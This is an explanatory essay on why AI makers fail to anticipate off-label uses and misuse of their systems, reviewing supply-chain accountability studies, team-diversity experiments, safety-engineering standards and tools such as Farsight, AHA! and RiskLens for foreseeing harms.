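The drug designers were experts on toxicity, but they missed a use of their own software that took them five minutes to see, because nobody had asked them about it and they hadn't asked themselves. Shahar Avin, a researcher on risk at Cambridge, told Chemistry World that the experiment was less surprising than the shock it caused, because trying it should have been "fairly natural" for anyone with such a model. The chemist Jeffrey Kovac was more sympathetic and mentioned CFCs, refrigerants that seemed a great advance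 until scientists learned what they did to the environment. But the inventors of CFCs would have needed new science to foresee that harm, while the drug designers already had the knowledge they needed.

Arms-control specialists were already looking for this kind of threat, but the people writing the software worked in a different field and had no reason to talk to them. Switzerland started the conference series in 2014 to watch for advances in chemistry and biology that might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. Urbina looked for guidance on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and found none.

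### Someone else's job

Work inside the AI industry is divided too. Engineers build software from *modules*, parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside, which saves a great deal of effort. For example, a researcher might publish a result, volunteers might turn it into free software, and a contractor might adapt that software to the cameras that watch a power plant's fence. None of them has to understand the whole system, and the researcher may never hear of the power plant.

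Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job. One who worked on general tools compared the work to making the machinery that makes pipe, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation expected the client who deployed the service to deal with bias. A technical lead at a company that sells virtual-reality services to defence firms was much closer to the users, but programme managers there acted as a buffer, so the engineers could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

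Dividing the work this way leaves people with less of the knowledge and sense of duty they need to foresee how a system will be used. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, explains that judging a system's likely harms requires knowing where its data came from and what customers will do with the system, and that modular work spreads this knowledge among people who never meet. Customers also become harder to track as their number grows. One person Widder and Nafus interviewed knew all the clients of a piece of software and was confident that none did harm, but expected to lose track once there were 10,000.

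Commercial pressure also discourages people from asking ethical questions. Another interviewee said that the company was already losing customers and that raising ethics with each one would create a "bottleneck". Someone else didn't consider such questions because no time was allocated for them. The problem in both cases is more that employers don't pay people to look for harm than that people can't foresee it.

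The best evidence for this is an engineer who checked how a client would use the software. The client wanted it for what it called "object tracking". The engineer watched the training videos and saw garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night. The software would follow their movements and report anyone who took a short rest as doing nothing. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they let it slide until the client withdrew. The harm wasn't hard to imagine after watching the videos, but Widder and Nafus suggest that this engineer may have been the only one who did.

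Widder and Nafus's 27 interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and they were published before ChatGPT appeared. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still uses them to describe the industry but doesn't test the finding again. More recent papers mostly add reasons to expect the problem to persist. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that suppliers don't share what they know about risks, probably because of commercial confidentiality. It adds that some risks arise only when several suppliers' components interact, so they don't appear until somebody uses the finished system. No supplier could find such a risk by testing its own component.

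AI components are also harder to separate and inspect than the parts of a machine. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares them to a "blended soup". When a company uses its own data to further train another company's model, nobody can easily tell which of the finished model's behaviors came from which company. Each company can then plausibly blame the other, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment.

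Knowledge also gets lost within a single company. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI LEGO*, held hour-long sessions with eight people from American AI teams: four developers, two product managers and two interface designers. Developers make the early technical choices, such as what data to use, while managers and interface designers usually understand the users better and are well placed to spot harm. Five of the eight described communication between the two sides as inefficient. All eight thought that people with technical expertise should draw up the first plan, but three acknowledged that it is hard to put such a plan in terms the others can evaluate. Their usual project software was built for tracking tasks quickly and left little room for such discussion. Half thought that meetings to explain the technical documents were impractical and unnecessary.

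Eight people is a very small sample, and Wu and colleagues were designing a tool to solve this problem, so they had some reason to find it. But the result fits Widder and Nafus's interviews, in which a researcher who talked to customers regularly saw engineers fill in the company's ethics forms instead.

### Unintended or unanticipated?

All four explanations assume that the designers didn't know. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, think this assumption is often too generous. They describe a coffee-shop conversation, a composite of several they have had. An enthusiast for "smart cities" praises a central traffic-control system because it would clear the road for ambulances. A colleague points out that it would also allow mass surveillance, that one successful attack could paralyse the city, and that patients who arrive sooner may still wait for hours at the hospital. The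 enthusiast shrugs and says there are always unintended consequences.

Someone who warns of a system's "unintended consequences" has already anticipated them. Parvin and Pollock argue that the phrase confuses consequences nobody intended with consequences nobody foresaw. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't intend to hit a child but can anticipate it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who started the modern discussion in 1936, wrote about "unanticipated" consequences. Later writers increasingly said "unintended". According to Frank de Zwart, whom Parvin and Pollock cite, this change made it easy to assume that policymakers were ignorant of harms they had knowingly accepted.

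Merton listed ignorance, error and "the imperious immediacy of interest" among the obstacles to foresight. The last means wanting the immediate result so much that one doesn't consider other results. More information won't fix this. For example, xAI had plenty of warning about Grok's images, but Musk was intent on getting people to use the chatbot more.

The criticism also applies to the phrase "failures of imagination", which implies that designers lacked ideas when they may have lacked the will to act. It applies, too, to the engineers who thought of harm as someone else's job. Parvin and Pollock describe how people claim authority over a small area and modestly say they have no power outside it, even when they know what will happen there.

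However, a composite conversation can't show how often people use the phrase as an excuse. The objection can also go too far. For almost any technology, someone has predicted almost any harm, and the colleague in the coffee shop raises several in one reply. A company can't act on every prediction, so an earlier prediction of a harm doesn't prove that the maker neglected it.

### Telling ignorance from neglect

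Makers may not have known of a use and had no reasonable way to find out. They may not have known but could easily have found out. Or they may have known and gone ahead without reasonable precautions. Only the third case is neglect of a known risk, but makers bear some blame in the second case too, and it seems to be common.

Investigators can't read minds, but several kinds of evidence help:

| Evidence | Suggests ignorance | Suggests neglect |
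|---|---|---|
| Earlier warnings | None, or so general that they fit any product | Specific, and received by someone who could act |
| Distance from the planned use | Foreseeing it would have taken new knowledge | The system does its usual task on a different target |
| Similar products | None had caused this harm | People had already abused them in the same way |
| Response on learning of the use | The makers investigate, restrict the use or tell others | They carry on, or advertise it |

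The evidence has to date from before the harm, because almost anything looks predictable afterwards. The exception is the makers' response to the harm, which may be the most revealing evidence because it shows what they do when they can no longer claim they didn't know.

By these tests, Grok's images are a clear case of neglect, because the warnings were specific and similar apps had already done the same harm. The drug designers belong in the middle group. No one had warned them, and they stopped and told others as soon as they understood, but they could have found the problem years earlier with a few minutes' thought.

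Epic's Deterioration Index is harder to classify as neglect. Epic promoted the score for use on Covid-19 patients, which looks bad, but it also helped hospitals measure how well the score worked, as a responsible company would. The judgment depends on how strongly Epic vouched for the score before it had the evidence.

A company that searches for harmful uses creates a written record of what it knew. Judging companies only by what they knew therefore rewards them for not looking, because they can then truthfully say they had no idea. It is better to judge them by what a reasonable search would have found. The EU's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is consistent with this standard, since it refers to what can be foreseen, not to what the provider foresaw.

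The standard for a reasonable search also changes over time. In 2020 Ekins could honestly say that nobody in the business had thought about drug software being used to design poisons. A company selling such software today can't make that claim, because the warning was published in 2022.

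## Would a more diverse design team foresee more?

If designers overlook uses because they picture users like themselves, an obvious remedy is to hire designers who differ from one another. It's plausible that people with other backgrounds notice uses and harms that a uniform team misses, but backgrounds can differ in at least three ways, and a team can be diverse in one way without being diverse in the others.

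People can differ *demographically*, in sex, age, ethnicity and the like, or *professionally*, in training and work, as the drug designers differ from an arms-control specialist. They can also differ in whether they have been *on the receiving end* of a similar system. Someone who has been stalked would probably see quickly how a stalker could use a photo-search tool.

Stinson and Vlaad (2024), in *A feeling for the algorithm*, call this last kind of knowledge "standpoint expertise". They stress that people gain it by living through something and reflecting on it, not just by belonging to a group. A woman who has never claimed welfare benefits may know no more than her male colleagues about how fraud-detection software affects claimants.

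Much of the public argument has been about a soap dispenser. In a 2017 video, it dispenses soap for a white man but not for a Black man, until he holds a white paper towel under it. Many viewers said that a dark-skinned employee would have found the fault before release. That seems likely, because computer scientists often test their programs on themselves first. Stinson and Vlaad note that the three most cited papers on face recognition all include the authors' own faces among the test images. Other viewers objected that anyone who thought to test several skin tones would also have found the fault.

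The dispenser also failed at its intended purpose. Noticing that a product doesn't work on your own hand is much easier than guessing what a stranger will do with it. And a company can't hire someone from every group its product might affect, because a small firm has too few jobs and no firm should employ children.

### Experiments on bias

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest experiment. About 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them on a university training course, each wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from the kind of information in a job application. Each engineer then applied the algorithm to 20,000 new people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The researchers knew the real scores, so they could measure the errors. They also tested the algorithms on pairs of applicants who were identical except for their sex.

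The researchers randomly gave some engineers representative training data and gave the rest data with realistic gaps. Some of those with the flawed data also got a reminder about bias, either alone or with a short technical guide. Most of the bias in the predictions came from the flawed data. The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. This result is weak for Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5% of the sample, or about 20 people.

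But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, and this was especially true of men. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore worked better than averaging two men's, although neither sex was more accurate. If two people's errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

When ρ is 1, the two make identical errors and averaging gains nothing. When ρ is 0, averaging halves the variance.

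Something similar could apply to foresight. Suppose each of two designers would overlook a particular misuse half the time. If they have the same blind spots, both will overlook it half the time, but if their blind spots are unrelated, both will do so only a quarter of the time. A mixed team could therefore foresee more even if none of its members had unusual insight.

However, Cowgill's engineers worked alone, and the researchers calculated the averages afterwards, so nobody had to raise an awkward point in a meeting or persuade a sceptical colleague. In a real team, a warning from one member helps only if the others take it seriously.

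Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, did have people work together. They randomly paired 54 software engineering students and gave each pair 24 possible features of an AI system for approving bank loans. Eight features promoted fair treatment, eight risked unfairness and eight were neutral. One of the risky ones would single out applicants from poor neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The pairs scored each feature from 1 (do not build) to 4 (top priority). Afterwards the researchers compared the 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQ member with the 14 pairs in which both students were heterosexual:

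| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair features rejected, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Both kinds of good decision, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair features rejected or unfair ones given top priority | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs rejected about one more unfair feature, but they were also less keen on the fair ones, so the overall difference is less than half a feature out of 16. The researchers ran no significance tests because there were so few pairs. They chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after collecting the data, because it happened to split the pairs about evenly. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. The difference in the last row is too small to trust because each pair rated 16 fair or unfair features, but the published averages add up to 15.92 for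 one group and 16.08 for the other, a discrepancy about as large as the difference.

The paper's title therefore claims more than the results support. The students also judged features that someone else had already written down, whereas foreseeing an off-label use means thinking of something that isn't on the list.

### What practitioners report

*The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026), by two of the same researchers and a third, draws on interviews with 25 software professionals from four AI projects at one company with offices in Brazil and Portugal. One project was a sign-language translator. An interviewee recalled that having a deaf person on the team "completely changed the way we worked", and another said a deaf colleague led the team to rethink how people would interact with the system. On another project, the team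 revised its data to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin.

These examples show how a colleague's experience can change a design, but not how often that happens. They also don't show what a uniform team would have missed, because no uniform team built the same product. A team that consulted deaf people without hiring any might have learned the same things. Interviewees can't report harms their team never noticed.

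The answers may also be too positive. The interviews weren't anonymous, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have given socially acceptable answers. Nobody mentioned conflict or poor communication, although other studies of diverse software teams have found both.

### How experts and the public see risk

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' ratings averaged 19 for risk and 15 for benefit, while the public's averaged 35 for risk and −5 for benefit.

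Experts also seemed to give risk less weight than the public did when judging whether a development would be good overall. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for experts and twice as much for the public. This result is less certain, because risk carried about the same weight in both groups when the researchers analysed the answers by statement instead of by person.

The averages hide large differences between statements. These are the ratings of how likely each development is:

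| Within ten years, AI... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 |
| prefers certain groups of people | +67 | +13 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | +56 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | +26 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |

Experts were more likely than the public to expect criminal misuse and favouritism, and they rated both as riskier. This counts against the idea that experts are simply blind to misuse. Outsiders might contribute more on loneliness, which can result from using a chatbot in ways its makers never planned. But the survey can't show which group is right, and academics don't necessarily design products.

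Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on surveys in 2024, found that 53% of male AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use, compared with 30% of female experts. The women worried far more about bias, inaccurate information and the misuse of personal data. But men and women felt similarly about AI being used to impersonate people, which is the concern closest to deliberate misuse. Pew surveyed too few Black or Hispanic experts to analyse them separately.

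A field with more women would therefore probably worry more about some harms. But predicting that an employer will use a gate-entry system to catch latecomers takes much more than a general worry about bias.

### Different perspectives or different backgrounds?

How much the members of a team differ from one another may also matter. In *Subjective Perspectives within Learned Representations Predict High-Impact Innovation*, Cao, Pan and Evans (2025) studied millions of scientists, inventors, entrepreneurs, screenwriters and Wikipedia contributors. They used language models to build a kind of map of ideas and placed people on it according to their earlier work. A team has high *background diversity* if its members' earlier work lies far apart on the map. It has high *perspective diversity* if its members approach the joint project from different directions, which even people with similar earlier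 work can do.

In all five fields, teams with diverse perspectives did better, but teams with diverse backgrounds did worse, probably because people with similar backgrounds understand each other more easily. In 89,575 scientific papers, authors who brought a new perspective were more likely to have generated ideas or drafted the text. Those who brought only a distant background were more likely to have done marginal jobs such as editing.

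The study measured success by citations, funding, film ratings or the quality of an article. These are measures of creative achievement, and foreseeing harm may need a different team. An arms-control specialist probably wouldn't have helped the drug company find more medicines, but could have warned it that the software might also find chemical weapons. The map also reflects only people's earlier work, so the study doesn't show whether demographic differences or experience of being harmed by misuse would help.

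Difficulty communicating does seem relevant to foresight. Stinson and Vlaad argue that when two sets of experts work together, some people must know enough of both fields to translate. Their best example is the AIDS activists of the late 1980s, who learned medical vocabulary and joined medical debates. The activists knew how the disease was affecting their communities, and the doctors knew how to test drugs. Together they developed a more practical kind of clinical trial that neither group would have produced alone.

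### A test of foresight itself

Almost none of this research measures whether anyone foresaw an off-label use. An experiment could do so by giving teams a set of AI products that companies were about to release. Researchers would randomly assign people to teams of four, with equal time, pay and technical skill. Some teams would be uniform, some mixed by sex and ethnicity, and some mixed by profession, while others would include a person who had been subject to a similar system.

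Before release, each team would list the ten unplanned uses it thought most likely, with a probability and a possible harm for each. The limit of ten would prevent teams from doing well simply by listing everything. Two years later, judges who didn't know which team had written which list would compare the lists with what people had done, using complaints, news reports and the companies' usage records. Other participants would write their lists alone, and the researchers would merge them to separate the benefit of having different people from the benefit of letting them talk.

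The experiment would need about 64 teams of each kind, or more than 1,000 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The researchers would also face an ethical problem if a team foresaw something dangerous, because they could hardly keep quiet about it for two years. Using older products would avoid the wait, but participants might already know what happened with those products.

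### Knowing and being heard

Supporters of diverse teams think diversity within the team protects against bias better than a separate review does. One of de Souza Santos's interviewees said that without real diversity, even structured ethics reviews risk becoming superficial. There is also a case for fair hiring that doesn't depend on whether diverse teams foresee more.

Sceptics reply that incentives and authority matter more than who is on the team. Cowgill's experiment partly supports them. A third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives once they had it. Most engineers who received the technical guide didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. An expert in Pew's survey, quoted by eWeek, doubted that responsibility much influences what companies pursue or how quickly they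 release it.

Stinson and Vlaad favour diversity but accept much of this objection. They write that a lone representative with no allies and no power to change the institution has little effect, and may leave the field from fatigue. Companies can also hire people for their different perspective and then deny them the resources or freedom to act on it.

Which side is right depends on why the makers failed to act. Safety staff had already warned X about sexualised images, so a colleague with a different background would mostly have repeated a warning that managers were already ignoring. The drug designers hadn't thought of the danger, so such a colleague could have helped, although a question from a conference was enough to make them consider it.

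## Which methods help designers anticipate other uses, and how well do they work?

Companies can consider how someone might misuse their products before a conference asks them to. Safety engineers have long done this routinely for machines, and researchers have now adapted their methods to AI and built software to help.

### What safety engineers do

In international safety standards, "misuse" means any use the designer didn't intend, including innocent ones. ISO 12100, the machinery standard, tells designers to consider misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour, and the definition in the EU's AI Act is very similar.

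The designer starts by writing down the machine's limits, such as what it is for, who will operate it and where. The standard then lists kinds of behaviour that take people outside those limits. Workers reach into a jammed machine by reflex, stop paying attention, choose the easiest way to do a job, or come under pressure to keep the machine running. Children may get near it. A designer who goes through this list can easily foresee that workers paid by the piece will find a way round a guard that takes a minute to open.

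The designer then estimates each risk and reduces it in a fixed order: redesign the machine to remove the danger, fit a guard if that isn't possible, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. Warnings come last because they work only on people who read and obey them.

ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, makes the estimate more explicit. The manufacturer lists the foreseeable misuses and traces how each could lead to a hazardous situation and then harm. The probability of harm is the probability of the hazardous situation multiplied by the probability that it then hurts someone. Suppose 2% of the readings from an adult blood-pressure cuff are taken from children, and one in 500 of those leads to a harmful treatment. The probability of harm is 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.00004, or four harmed patients per 100,000 readings. The manufacturer weighs that figure against the severity of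 the harm. It must also collect information on the device after it goes on sale and revise the analysis, which can reveal uses it missed.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, is the most relevant of the three to AI because it covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may not see well enough in fog, or a driver may switch on a motorway assistant in a city. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are dangerous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers redesign the system to address known dangers, and use road tests and simulations to find unknown ones. The standard excludes deliberate alteration of the system, so it helps more with careless drivers than with malicious ones.

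Security engineers focus on malicious use. Software designers often describe a system through *use cases*, which state what someone wants to do with it and the steps involved. Around 2000, Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed adding *misuse cases*, which describe what a hostile person would want to do. Designers draw both kinds on one diagram, with arrows from each misuse to the function it threatens and from each defence to the misuse it hinders.

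For example, customers want to recover their lost accounts, and thieves will want to use the same process to take over other people's. The designers might respond by sending a code to the customer's email address. A thief would then try to change that address first, so the designers need a defence against that too. Such a diagram for Meta's support assistant would probably have included the thief.

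### Adapting the steps to AI

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, adapted misuse cases to AI as a proposed supplement to NIST's risk framework. They define a misuse case broadly enough to include accidents by ordinary users, so their steps cover off-label use as well. In outline, a team should:

1. Start from the intended use and look for other beneficial uses, by brainstorming, reading about similar systems and studying what competitors do. The list should include uses that customers might try even if the company doesn't want to pursue them.
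2. List the ways someone could misuse the system, through malice or by accident, with the help of published catalogues of attacks and failures. For each one, the team notes whether it is an attack on the system or a way of using the system against someone else.
3. Involve people from product development, operations, user research, policy and ethics. Security staff join them to look for misuse, and marketing and sales staff join them to look for beneficial uses.
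4. Give employees and outsiders a protected way to report concerns.
5. Assess the risks of each plausible use, including how severe the harm could be, on a scale from very low to very high.
6. Decide which uses are unacceptable or need special precautions, and tell the people concerned.

The team looks for misuse again at every stage of development and at least once a year. Barrett and colleagues also warn against dropping a severe scenario just because nobody can measure its probability.

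Including salespeople is a good idea because they can help identify harmful uses as well as beneficial ones. A customer who wants to use a gate-entry system to record attendance may well ask the supplier's salesperson whether it can do that, long before an engineer hears about it.

Barrett and colleagues asked reviewers and test users to check whether the guidance was clear and practical, but don't report an experiment on whether teams that follow the steps foresee more uses.

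### A homework tool, step by step

Suppose a company has built a tool that gives feedback on school essays. A pupil aged 14 to 16 pastes in a draft, and the tool suggests improvements and scores the draft's clarity out of 100. In the company's tests, pupils who used the tool improved their next draft more than pupils who didn't. The company expects 200,000 users.

A team that follows the steps might list these other uses. The ratings are educated guesses, as a real team's would be before release. On Barrett and colleagues' scale, "moderate" harm to a person is significant but not life-threatening, and "high" harm can include death.

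| Other use | What would break | Likelihood | Severity | Design response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers use the score as a grade | Nobody has tested whether the score ranks different pupils fairly | High | Low for one essay, moderate for a final mark | Remove the score, or validate it for grading |
| Schools look for cheats | Style can change for innocent reasons | Medium | Moderate | Show comments about style only to the pupil |
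| Employers screen job applicants | The applicants are adults writing a different kind of text, often in a second language | Low | Moderate | Remove the score and sell only to schools |
| Pupils confide in the tool | It corrects the grammar of a cry for help | Very low for any one pupil, near certain overall | High | Recognise such messages and offer help instead of feedback |

Grading is the easiest use to predict. A teacher with 90 essays to mark and a score already on the screen will be tempted to use that score, and taking the easiest way to do a job is on the machinery standard's list. A bad grade matters more than a bad suggestion because the pupil can't ignore it. The company could remove the score, but teachers might reasonably want help with marking. In that case, it would be better to test the score for grading than to pretend nobody will use it that way.

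Using the tool to catch cheats would go wrong more often than teachers might expect. Suppose it flags a sudden change of style in 40% of essays that someone else wrote and in 10% of honest ones. If 50 of 1,000 essays are by someone else, a school that treats the flag as evidence of cheating will catch 20 cheats and accuse 95 honest pupils. The same flag does no harm as a private comment to a pupil who is revising a draft.

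The company might easily miss the employers because they aren't its customers, but an employer could open an account and paste in cover letters. Barrett and colleagues suggest checking whether any potential use would be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and this one probably would be.

Confiding shows why a team should consider the total number of cases as well as the chance that any one person will do it. If one pupil in 2,000 writes about self-harm or abuse at home in a given year, the company can expect

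200,000 × 1/2,000 = 100 such messages a year

The right response is also less obvious than for the other uses. Alerting a teacher could get help to a child quickly, but it could also expose a private matter by mistake or teach pupils not to write honestly. Before release, the company would need to agree with schools on how the tool should respond, and test it on indirect messages as well as explicit ones.

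The steps would also reveal good uses. Adults learning English might like the tool, and the company could test it with them and widen its intended purpose.

### Software that suggests uses

Following these steps takes time and a habit of thinking about harm, and many people who build AI applications have neither. For *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts for language models. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually considered harm when writing prompts.

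Farsight is an add-on for software in which people write prompts for AI applications. It compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database and displays a warning symbol, which becomes more prominent if many of the reports resemble the prompt. A language model then suggests who might use the application and for what, and sorts the suggestions into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuse. Users can also build a tree that branches from each use to the people affected and from each person to possible harms. They can edit or delete anything the model suggests. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the tree.

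Wang and colleagues tested the tool on 42 other Google employees. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then received one of three kinds of help to examine software that detects toxic language. The comparison group got a written guide, which combined Microsoft's questions for designers with a published list of types of harm. Finally, everyone listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. The table shows how many more harms people listed in the last task than in the first:

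| Help received in between | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

The study's design is good because it tests what people learned rather than what the software wrote for them. The researchers conclude that the full version was more effective on every measure, but the simpler version did slightly better on this one, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

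A longer list of harms isn't necessarily a better one. Seven raters judged how likely and how severe the harms were, without knowing who had used which tool, and their ratings showed no significant change in either. But the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. When one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, three raters scored the likelihood at 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. With ratings this inconsistent, the study couldn't have detected much of an improvement in quality.

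The most encouraging result for anticipating other uses is that, after using Farsight, more people started from who might use the feature and why. At first, most had started from ways it could fail. The tool also suggested uses that surprised people, such as personnel departments running the toxicity detector on job applicants. However, the last task came straight after the training, so nobody knows whether the change in approach lasts.

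ExploreGen is another tool that starts from uses. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes it as generating possible uses of a technology, then classifying each under the EU AI Act's risk categories. That order seems sensible because the same technology can fall into different categories depending on its use.

### Software that starts from faults

Other tools take the use as given and help designers identify whom the system's faults would hurt. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short description of a system and a list of things it might do wrong, such as rejecting a qualified job applicant. A language model lists the people affected. The tool then makes a grid, with a row for each kind of person and a column for each fault, and turns every cell into an unfinished story in which the reader is that person, the system has made that mistake, and the reader may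 be harmed. Crowd workers and a language model complete the stories by explaining why.

The researchers tried this on systems for hiring, loans, content moderation, monitoring workplace messages and diagnosing disease. They collected 4,113 answers from 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and only 7% were nonsense or didn't describe a harm. The combined answers covered a wider range of harms than those from either source alone. For content moderation, the workers' answers covered about 14 kinds of harm per affected group and the model's about 13, compared with 18 for the two combined. Some of that gain may come from having twice as many answers, since each source completed every story three times. But the two sources also tended to produce answers about different kinds of harm, so combining them probably does help.

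Nine responsible AI professionals then looked through the results, and all of them found plausible harms they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the human moderators in the content-moderation case, despite knowing how stressful their job is.

AHA! is less useful for anticipating other uses because its stories specify what happens with the system's output. According to a footnote, when a story left this out in early trials, both the crowd workers and the model wrote about problematic uses of the system instead of the consequences of its errors. The researchers wanted consequences, so they added the detail. Someone looking for off-label uses could remove it.

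Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, use a similar grid, but its columns are five types of bias that can enter a system between data collection and use. One, "deployment bias", means using a model in a context it wasn't designed for. They wrote 40 scenarios about diagnosis and hiring, and asked 251 students and GPT-4 to choose up to two harms for each from a fixed list. When deployment bias affected a patient, 47% of the answers included damage to health or well-being, and 42% included alienation.

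This gives designers a rough idea of what people expect to follow from each type of bias, but the evidence is thin. Each scenario got only about 16 answers. The harms that students chose differed between types of bias at the usual level of statistical significance in only one of the eight combinations of field and affected party. Four more passed a looser threshold that the researchers chose. Some students ticked "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. The scenarios also stated how people were using the system, so the students had no chance to think of uses that the designers had overlooked.

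### Learning from other products' accidents

Tang, Zhang and Huang built RiskLens, a tool that looks for past incidents that could happen again with a new product. It draws on 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. Users can choose any of 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new software, or describe another.

OpenAI's GPT-4o first describes the product by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field it is for and the people who use it. The tool then scores each incident:

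relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + ... + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they don't, and *s* measures how similar their descriptions are. The β weights set how much each match counts, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The model learned these values from 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. Among the features, a shared type of technology counted most and a shared way of interacting with users counted least. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, with a scenario of how something similar could happen to the new product and suggestions for preventing it.

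For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case in which researchers got ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only the descriptions returned an incident in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge. The phishing case is more useful for anticipating how people might misuse an email tool.

GPT-4o judged 246 such comparisons and preferred RiskLens's choice in 86.2% of them. But GPT-4o had also assigned the features and supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens's model, so the tool may have learned to match GPT-4o's judgments more than to assess risk accurately. Tang and colleagues partly addressed this by having one member of their team judge 50 of the comparisons, and that person agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. A larger check by outsiders would be more convincing.

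The researchers also asked 21 people with experience of AI, mostly students and researchers, to draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, once before using the tool and again afterwards. The participants rated their second plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness. But the study had no control group, and people usually think better of a plan once they have spent longer on it.

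Past incidents are persuasive because they really happened. But incident databases miss most of what journalists don't report, so designers who rely on them can miss the same problems. A product could look safe only because it is too new to resemble anything in the database.

### Asking the public

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans with no special expertise to imagine how AI might be used and misused. The participants read about two fictional technologies, one similar to current chatbots and one from five to ten years in the future, and listed tasks that each could do. They then chose the task they thought would change most and described the benefits of using AI for it, the harm that failure or deliberate misuse could cause, and the people affected. Finally, they considered what would happen if nobody developed AI for the task and decided whether anyone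 should.

The participants were interested mainly in uses that would improve everyday life or society, whereas most AI development, according to Mun and colleagues, focuses on business. They also raised harms that complement those in experts' lists, such as a loss of trust in institutions. This suggests that the public could help a company notice personal uses of a product it thinks of as office software. But the study did not ask developers or experts the same questions. Companies and experts produced their work for other purposes, so the differences may partly reflect the questions the participants were asked.

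More designers should ask what would happen if a use were not developed. Ratings of the benefits and harms of going without the AI predicted people's final decisions better than ratings of the benefits and harms of having it. Most methods for anticipating harm leave out what people would lose if a company blocked a use, which makes it easy to forbid uses such as a smart speaker's unplanned help with speech therapy.

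The survey asked about imaginary technologies that could do almost anything. A company would learn more by asking the same questions about its own product, ideally of people who had tried it.

### Too many ideas?

Several of the professionals who tried AHA! worried that it replaces the problem of thinking of harms with the problem of reading through hundreds of them. The real work then becomes, as one put it, "filtering out what are the actionable harms". AHA! produced an average of more than 800 answers for each system, which would take nearly 14 hours to read at one a minute.

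Buçinca and colleagues reply that crowd workers could rate the harms by severity, so that teams would know where to start. They are wary of having software set the priorities, because those depend on whose values count. They recommend using AHA! mainly as a second check, after the team has tried to think of harms itself. That would also ease the worry that people will copy the tool's answers into a form without learning to anticipate harm.

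Severity ratings don't look like a dependable solution, since the raters in the Farsight study hardly agreed on them. RiskLens avoids the problem by showing five incidents at a time, but the usefulness of such a short list depends on how well the incidents are ranked.

A team may find it easier to sort the imagined harms by what it would do about them, since hundreds of harms may require only a dozen decisions. In the homework example, removing the score would deal with most of the risk from both grading and hiring, and might also prevent uses that nobody had listed, such as parents comparing their children. The team can decide to remove it without knowing which use is worse.

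Long lists can also be useful. One professional thought that telling executives about "700 issues" with a system might persuade them to pay for more legal staff. But some people who used Farsight felt anxious because it showed them harms they couldn't prevent, and one feared that it would exhaust people's limited empathy.

### Did the uses happen, and did the products change?

Nearly all of this research counts or rates imagined harms. None of the studies of these tools followed real products to see whether people later used them in the ways a tool had suggested. A tool could therefore do well in every test described above by producing many plausible ideas, even if none came true.

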